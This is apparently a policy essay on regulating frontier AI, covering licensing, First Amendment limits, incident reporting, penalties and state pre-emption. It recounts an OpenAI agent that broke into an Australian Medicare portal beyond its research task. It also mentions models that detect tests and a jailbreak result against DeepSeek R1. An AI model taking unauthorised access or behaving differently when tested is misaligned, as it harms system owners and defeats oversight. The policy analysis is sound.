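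The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. The others cover discrimination, unfair commercial practices, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. None of the 31 specifically concerns pathogens or hacking.

This makes the Chinese system easier to run than an American one would be. An official can read an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and see in seconds whether it breaks the rules, but testing whether a model can help with biological weapons takes weeks and may still be inconclusive. The Chinese system is mainly evidence that a state can staff a review process and make companies wait for it.

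China's review process isn't especially transparent either. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed its first review for unclear reasons. The company asked competitors what to change, made some guesses and passed months later. Anthropic faced much the same problem in June, though over a security concern rather than a political one.

Registration has not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models, such as Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic used as a comparison in the Fable case. That weakens the claim that any form of approval will ruin an AI industry. But the Chinese rules do not apply to research, internal use or services offered only abroad, so companies can develop a model and offer it abroad while they wait for registration. A licence like MONITOR's could delay access for all of a company's customers at once.

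### Whether a licence to release is a licence to speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and it could invalidate an approval requirement altogether. The objection has three premises:

1. A model, its weights or its answers are speech.
2. A ban on releasing them without official permission is a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that applies before anyone has spoken.
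3. The government cannot justify the restraint.

To support the first premise, opponents of licensing usually start with the encryption cases of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

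Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more lasting ruling from another appeals court that year. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it sent his case back to a lower court without deciding whether the licence was lawful. It also accepted that the government may have good reasons to regulate what code does. In 1996 a judge in Washington had rejected a similar challenge from the engineer Philip Karn, who could export a book of encryption code but not a disk with the same code.

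The encryption cases strongly suggest that source code is speech, but they left no binding ruling against requiring a licence to export it. In 2001 the Second Circuit agreed that a program for copying DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted the program's function.

Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because a programmer can read source code and learn an idea from it, but nobody can read a trillion numbers produced by training. Defenders of open weights can reply that scientists do study weights, and that researchers share results by publishing them. A model's answers look much more like speech, and the people who read them have a right to receive information. But the law on model output is also unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over the death of a teenager who had used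 Character.AI, declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

The second premise depends on what a release standard measures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film licensing case, the Supreme Court said that a censor must carry the burden of proof, may hold up a film only briefly before going to court, and must get a quick decision from a judge. In 2002 the Court ruled that a permit system for events in a Chicago park did not need these safeguards, because officials did not consider what applicants wanted to say.

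A biological standard is more exposed to legal challenge than a cyber standard, although biological weapons could kill many more people. A licence based on whether a model can break into computers by itself resembles the park permit, because the test measures conduct. Testing whether a model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus is closer to reviewing a film, because it examines the content of the model's answers.

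Even if the first two premises hold, the government can sometimes justify a restraint. It failed in 1971 to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, though the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even advice about peaceful activities. These cases suggest that a narrow standard aimed at weapons of mass destruction has a fair chance in court if officials have real evidence.

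A vague standard would have a much worse chance. The Cato Institute warns that political retaliation is especially likely with a product people can use for expression, and China's register shows how easily a power over releases can become a power over political content. An American official who could refuse a licence because a model was not "aligned" with national interests could use that power in the same way. Informal requests like the one about GPT-5.6 are harder to challenge. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing speech, but a company would first have to show that the request amounted to a threat.

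Supporters of licensing can answer most of the objection by writing the *Freedman* safeguards into the law. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* defends licensing, and its position is easier to defend if the statute names the dangers, sets a deadline and provides for a prompt decision by a judge. An open-ended wait for approval would be the design most vulnerable to legal challenge. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review could also fail if judges treated the model as speech. Anthropic's draft would be the safest, since the government would have to persuade a judge before blocking anything.

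Congress could get much of that legal safety without giving up speed. It could let the Secretary suspend a model for seven days on written evidence, and require the government to persuade a federal judge before extending the suspension. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to defend its directive in court by 19 June or restore users' access to Fable.

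## Detecting violations, setting penalties and reaching foreign developers

An official with the power to stop a model still has to find out when a developer has broken the rules. The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh what the developer gains by breaking them. Both tasks are harder when the developer is in another country. In the United States, the federal government and the states also disagree about who should do them.

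### How regulators find out

Most violations of a release standard would happen inside the company. If a developer skips a biological test, users cannot tell from the released model.

The developer's own reports are the quickest way to learn of a violation, but they depend on the developer noticing the problem and admitting it. An auditor doesn't need an admission but takes much longer. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer hires an auditor once a year. The auditor must describe any material departure from the developer's framework, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the government. A test skipped in February could therefore stay hidden until the following year, when customers may have moved on to a newer model.

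Officials can also demand records, but they need to know what to ask for, and a company may hand over very little, as OpenAI allegedly did in response to California's subpoenas. Employees know which records to ask for, but companies can pressure them not to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company and threatened to take away the vested shares of those who refused. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

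SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to give them a way to report anonymously within the company. But it protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 leaves a lot of dangerous conduct legal, so that engineer could report dangerous conduct and not be protected.

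The federal draft of June 2026 went further, protecting employees and independent contractors who reported violations of any federal law on AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill left these protections out. Capitol Releases explains that it updated only the parts of the draft that dealt with the Commerce Department, which may be why. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, and an employee could use that route. But the Under Secretary is required to review only developers' reports, and the incident-reporting provisions do not stop a company from firing an employee for making a report.

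Rewards for whistleblowers would also help regulators detect violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum fine is $300,000, which is not much for an AI engineer who risks a career and a large holding of shares. With a $500 million penalty, even a 10% reward would be $50 million.

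Outside researchers can catch problems that a company's own tests conceal. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University measured emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although the same model passed its laboratory tests. Volkswagen had written software that detected the test and turned on the full pollution controls only during it. AI models can also detect tests, so independent researchers should be free to study released models under normal conditions. Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get past safeguards, but a statute could protect researchers who do this in good faith and report what they find. This would not help with unreleased models, which outsiders cannot examine.

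### What developers must report, and how soon

The laws differ more in what they count as an incident than in how fast they want to hear about it.

| Law or bill | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
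| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same categories | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including major cyberattacks and harm to health, infrastructure or property | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Catastrophic harm, unauthorised access to weights, loss of control or dangerous deception, whether or not anyone is hurt | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
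| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts by a model to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access; weight theft; dangerous new abilities; near misses | 7 days, or sooner for imminent harm |

The last of these, Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has the broadest trigger. The bill would require a developer to report a disaster that it avoided only by luck, for instance because the user who got dangerous instructions did not want to follow them.

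The June draft in Congress gave developers 15 days to report, according to a summary from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, and the July bill cut this to 72 hours. A short deadline is reasonable for a first report if the developer can correct it later, which both the FRONTIER Act and Moran's bill allow. Developers can report within three days that an agent did something, but they often need longer to establish why.

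### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the safeguards of the company's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on Medicare's statistics portal without a password, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

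OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. It did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed the public tip inbox of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Sam Altman about the delay, which Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) put at nearly three months. The hack may also have compromised three other government systems, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

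A reporting duty would have removed only part of the 83-day delay between the breach and the email. OpenAI learned of the breach no later than 12 August, 54 days after it happened. A 72-hour deadline starting that day would have produced a report by 15 August, 26 days before the email, and Moran's seven-day deadline would have produced one by 19 August. Australia could have used the extra weeks to repair the portal and check its other systems. During those weeks, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it.

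Even that assumes the law covered the incident. SB 53 almost certainly would not have, because nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act covers "loss of control" but doesn't define it, so OpenAI could argue that it never lost control because it could have stopped the agent at any moment. Moran's bill is clearer because it names attempts to "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". Congress should put those words into any reporting law.

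A deadline alone would not fix two other problems. One is that the deadline starts only when the developer learns of an incident, which is why the first 54 days passed. A company that seldom checks its logs will therefore have little to report. The law should also require developers to monitor their agents and to review the logs within, say, a week of each run. The other problem is that the American reports go to American officials. Neither bill requires the developer to tell the owner of a computer its model broke into, so a foreign government would have to rely on Washington to pass the news on. A duty to notify the victim directly, through a contact monitored around the clock, would have helped Australia more than any report to the Commerce Department.

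### When breaking the rule pays

Detection matters because it determines how large a penalty has to be. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition in 1968. If G is the gain from breaking a rule, p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty, a company that cares only about money will obey when

p × F > G.

If launching a model early is worth $100 million and the chance of getting caught is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $100 million ÷ 0.2, or $500 million, to deter a violation. Doubling the chance of detection to 40% halves this to $250 million, so better audits and whistleblower protection can substitute for larger fines.

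American fines are much smaller. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026 ($17 billion, or about $185 million a day). The table compares the maximum fines for one violation that lasts eight weeks. The EU fine is based on an assumed yearly turnover of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

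| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Total after eight weeks | Largest gain it outweighs at a 20% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for a repeat offender | $600,000 |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day | $56 million | $11 million |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | $2 million per violation per day | $112 million | $22 million |
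| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About $2 billion | About $400 million |

Only the EU's maximum would outweigh a $100 million gain. This comparison slightly understates the deterrent effect of the American laws, because one decision can break several rules at once and a company that breaks the law also risks private lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. A company preparing to sell shares to the public has more reason than most to avoid a scandal. But SB 53's fine adds almost nothing to those pressures. When legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, it allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, but later amendments cut both by 90%.

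### Daily fines, turnover, suspension and prison

A daily fine gives a company that has broken a rule a reason to stop quickly. It works best for violations that clearly continue, such as failing to publish a framework. A company that skipped a test could argue that the violation ended when it ran the test, even if it had already made its profit. At $1 million a day, the fine would take 500 days to reach the $500 million in the example.

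Fines based on turnover grow with the company, so a legislature doesn't have to keep raising them. Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales. But the EU uses turnover from the previous financial year, which is a poor measure for AI companies. If a developer's sales grow tenfold in a year, the maximum fine falls to about one day of its current sales. Using the latest four quarters would largely solve this.

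Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. The largest fine under the EU's data protection law, which allows up to 4% of turnover, was the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. That was roughly 1% of Meta's revenue for the previous year. Companies will base their decisions on the fines they expect, so a high maximum deters very little if regulators rarely impose it.

Suspending a model takes away the revenue that made the violation worthwhile, but it also harms customers who did nothing wrong, as the loss of Fable 5 did in June. Delaying the company's next release would be fairer to them, since they could keep using the models they already have. If a developer released a model eight weeks early, regulators could make it wait an extra eight weeks before releasing the next one. With a 20% chance of detection, though, the delay would have to be about 40 weeks to fully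 deter the violation, and few regulators would dare to impose that.

Prison holds executives personally liable in a way that fines may not, because shareholders can pay an executive's fine. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order, or directs someone else to do so, could face up to 10 years in prison, and the company could owe $10 million a day. Regulators would almost certainly notice if a hosted model stayed online after such an order. But a developer making more than $10 million a day from the model could afford the fine, so the threat of prison would probably do more to make it comply.

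For ordinary violations, Congress could copy the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which chief executives must certify their companies' financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. An AI law could require a chief executive to certify that the company ran every required test on the version of the model it released. The crime should be lying about the tests. If executives could go to prison for an honest mistake about a model's abilities, sensible people would refuse the job or seek legal advice on every decision.

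### Penalties and honest reporting

Large penalties can make a company hide what it has done. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed old records, and a law that imposed a heavy fine for every incident would have given it a reason not to review them.

Suppose a company discovers that it broke a rule by accident, the penalty is $500 million, and there is a 20% chance that the regulator will find out. Hiding the violation costs $100 million on average and confessing costs $500 million, so the company will be tempted to hide it. Reducing the penalty to $90 million for companies that confess would remove that temptation, but a company could then deliberately launch a model early, earn $100 million, confess and keep $10 million.

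The law can encourage companies to confess without making violations worthwhile if it punishes concealment much more than the original violation. If the penalty is $150 million for a company that confesses and $1 billion for one that is caught hiding a violation, and the chance of being caught is 20%, hiding costs $200 million on average. Confessing is then cheaper than hiding, and obeying the rule is cheaper still if compliance costs less than $150 million. An agency could reduce the penalty for confessing more for accidents than for deliberate violations, though it would often struggle to tell them apart.

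Aviation has a simpler arrangement for small mistakes. Pilots can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, and the FAA generally does not fine or suspend a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Moran's bill would give developers more protection. No one could use a developer's report as evidence against that developer in a civil or criminal case, and no government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. Officials could still use the information to prevent a danger to the public or to enforce the reporting duty itself, and they could punish the underlying conduct if they proved it from other sources. Developers that failed to report would face penalties of up to $2 million a day.

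Protecting the report makes sense, but the ban on using the information to regulate goes too far. If five reports from one company showed that its agents kept escaping through the same kind of software, a regulator should be able to order the company to fix the problem without having to argue whether the order counts as regulation or prevention. A better rule would protect a company from fines for unintentional incidents that it reported on time, and let officials use the information for everything else.

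### Foreign hosted models

A regulator can punish a foreign developer only if the developer has something in the country to lose. Otherwise, fines may have little effect, as with Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photos on the internet. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of €90.5 million. Clearview maintained that EU law didn't apply to it, and the Dutch authority said the company didn't seem to have changed its behaviour. The authority then began to examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible.

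Regulators have more power over companies that want local customers. The EU AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, so officials have someone to send questions to. The FRONTIER Act would cover any developer operating in American interstate or foreign commerce. An emergency order under the act would also bind anyone who knew about it and acted together with the developer. An American cloud company that kept running a suspended Chinese model for its developer could owe $10 million a day, and it would have plenty of assets in the United States to pay with.

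App stores and payment companies give regulators similar leverage. In January 2025, the Italian data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what it did with users' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and by then its app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Such measures keep most ordinary users away, but a criminal can connect through another country in a few minutes.

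### Foreign weights that people have already copied

Much of this leverage disappears once a foreign developer publishes its weights. Chinese companies have released many of the strongest open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi series. A study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, reported by the Financial Times in November 2025, found that new Chinese open models had received 17% of downloads over the previous year, slightly more than American ones. Many of those copies now run on American and European computers.

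A regulator can at least test a foreign model's published weights without permission. CAISI did this with DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When its testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Such results can give businesses a reason to avoid a model and help the people responsible for defences know what to prepare for.

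Officials can also act against the companies that distribute a model. They could order Hugging Face to remove it and tell cloud companies not to offer it. They could also keep it off government computers, as Australia did with DeepSeek in 2025. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act applies to modified versions of a model, but it binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who act together with them. It may not bind a start-up that downloaded the weights on its own and sells a modified version. Congress could close this gap by extending the order to anyone in the United States who offers the model to the public.

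These measures mostly affect people who obey the law. A hospital would stop using the model, but an attacker would keep a copy. Removing a very dangerous model from the main websites is still worthwhile, because some would-be attackers are lazy or unskilled, but it can't undo the release. Only the developer's own government can prevent a release. Beijing could require Chinese companies to test whether their models can help with biological weapons before publishing the weights. An agreement with China on that single test would protect Americans better than any penalty Congress could write for Chinese developers.

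Supporters of American open models object that strict US rules would send users to Chinese ones. Like other arguments from marginal risk, this is convincing for a model no more dangerous than those already available, but not for the first model that could give real help with a pandemic weapon.

### When a developer stays away

A developer can also avoid a country's rules by not offering its model there. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. Apple began releasing its AI features in October 2024, but they reached European iPhones only in April 2025, a delay Apple blamed on the EU's competition rules for digital companies. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the EU about 11 weeks after launching it in the United States.

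In September 2024 Meta published open-weight versions of Llama 3.2 that could interpret images, but the licence gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Meta had complained earlier that year that European regulation was unpredictable. The licence discouraged European businesses from building on the models, but it could not stop anyone from downloading them.

Europeans lost access to useful products for a time, and opponents of strict rules are right to count this as a drawback. But privacy and competition law seem to have caused most of these delays, and most ended within a few months. Few developers would abandon the EU's market of about 450 million people to avoid an extra round of safety tests. A smaller country has less bargaining power and might do better to accept the results of tests in the EU or the United States than to demand its own.

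Keeping a model off a country's market protects people who would have used it, but not everyone else who lives there. The agent that broke into Medicare wasn't on sale anywhere, so no Australian release standard would have applied to it. The breach has strengthened the case for the AI safety law that the Australian government may introduce in 2027, according to Information Age. Such a law should cover harm inside the country as well as sales there. Australia could allow developers to sell AI services to Australians only if they promptly report every incident affecting Australian computers, including incidents involving unreleased models.

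### Federal law and state law

American states can reach every large developer, because all of them want customers in California and New York. One of the main disputes in Congress is whether the states will keep that power. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but the idea of overriding state law, known as pre-emption, soon returned.

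The June 2026 draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The Examiner's article, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, said the draft would not override existing laws such as the one in Illinois, so readers evidently disagreed about what it meant.

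The July text covered fewer subjects, barring only "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risk. States could still have enforced laws that don't single out AI developers, such as those cited in California's suit against OpenAI, as well as laws protecting children and rules for businesses that use AI.

The July override was narrower than the June one, but it had no end date and so could have been permanent. It was also unclear which obligations counted as "new". A state could argue that they are only those it adds after the federal law passes, which would leave SB 53 unaffected. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan suggests the opposite, since it lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as the clause's targets. Without another sentence defining the term, the courts would have had to settle the question.

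The revised FRONTIER Act would no longer override stronger state laws, and neither the MONITOR Act nor the SAFE AI Act would override them. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The FRONTIER Act may have lost its Republican sponsor over this change, at least for now. The sponsors had presented a uniform national standard as one of the bill's benefits in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office.

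The case for a single national rule is strongest for limits on the model itself. If California allowed an uplift of 25% and New York allowed only 15%, a developer would be unlikely to build a separate model for New York and would instead meet the New York limit everywhere. Voters in Texas would then live under a standard they had no say in. The Constitution does not necessarily prevent this. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

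Having to follow several incident-reporting rules is a small burden. A developer might have to send four versions of the same report, which is annoying but would do little to harm American innovation. California's SB 53 also lets the state's emergency services office accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least about as strict as the state's own.

The opposing risk is that federal officials won't enforce the law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) recommends a single standard with multiple enforcers so that the federal government isn't "a single point of failure". The July text let state attorneys general receive developers' reports and sue for the same fines the federal government could seek.

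Having more enforcers also raises the chance of detection. If federal officials catch 20% of violations and California independently catches 20%, together they catch 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The penalty needed to deter a violation worth $100 million to the developer then falls from $500 million to about $278 million. The real improvement would be smaller, because both would rely on many of the same reports and audits.

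The July text weakened this advantage. If a state sued over a violation of the rules on independent verification and the US attorney general sued over the same conduct, the state's lawsuit would have to stop, and it could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore sue it, settle for a small sum and leave the state with nothing. Congress could prevent this by requiring a judge to hear the state's objections before approving a settlement.

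Trahan's office cites the Clean Air Act as a precedent for sharing enforcement with states, but that law also generally lets states set stricter limits for factories than the federal ones, and lets California seek permission to set stricter limits for new cars. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants states to have the same freedom with AI, and in September it asked the Senate not to trade strong state laws for "weaker federal standards".

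A reasonable compromise would make reporting and testing uniform but let states be stricter. Congress would write one definition of an incident, one reporting form and one set of test conditions, so that a developer ran each test only once. States could set stricter limits on test results, impose higher fines and bring their own cases. Companies would still have to meet the strictest state's limit, but a strong enough federal standard would give most states little reason to go beyond it.
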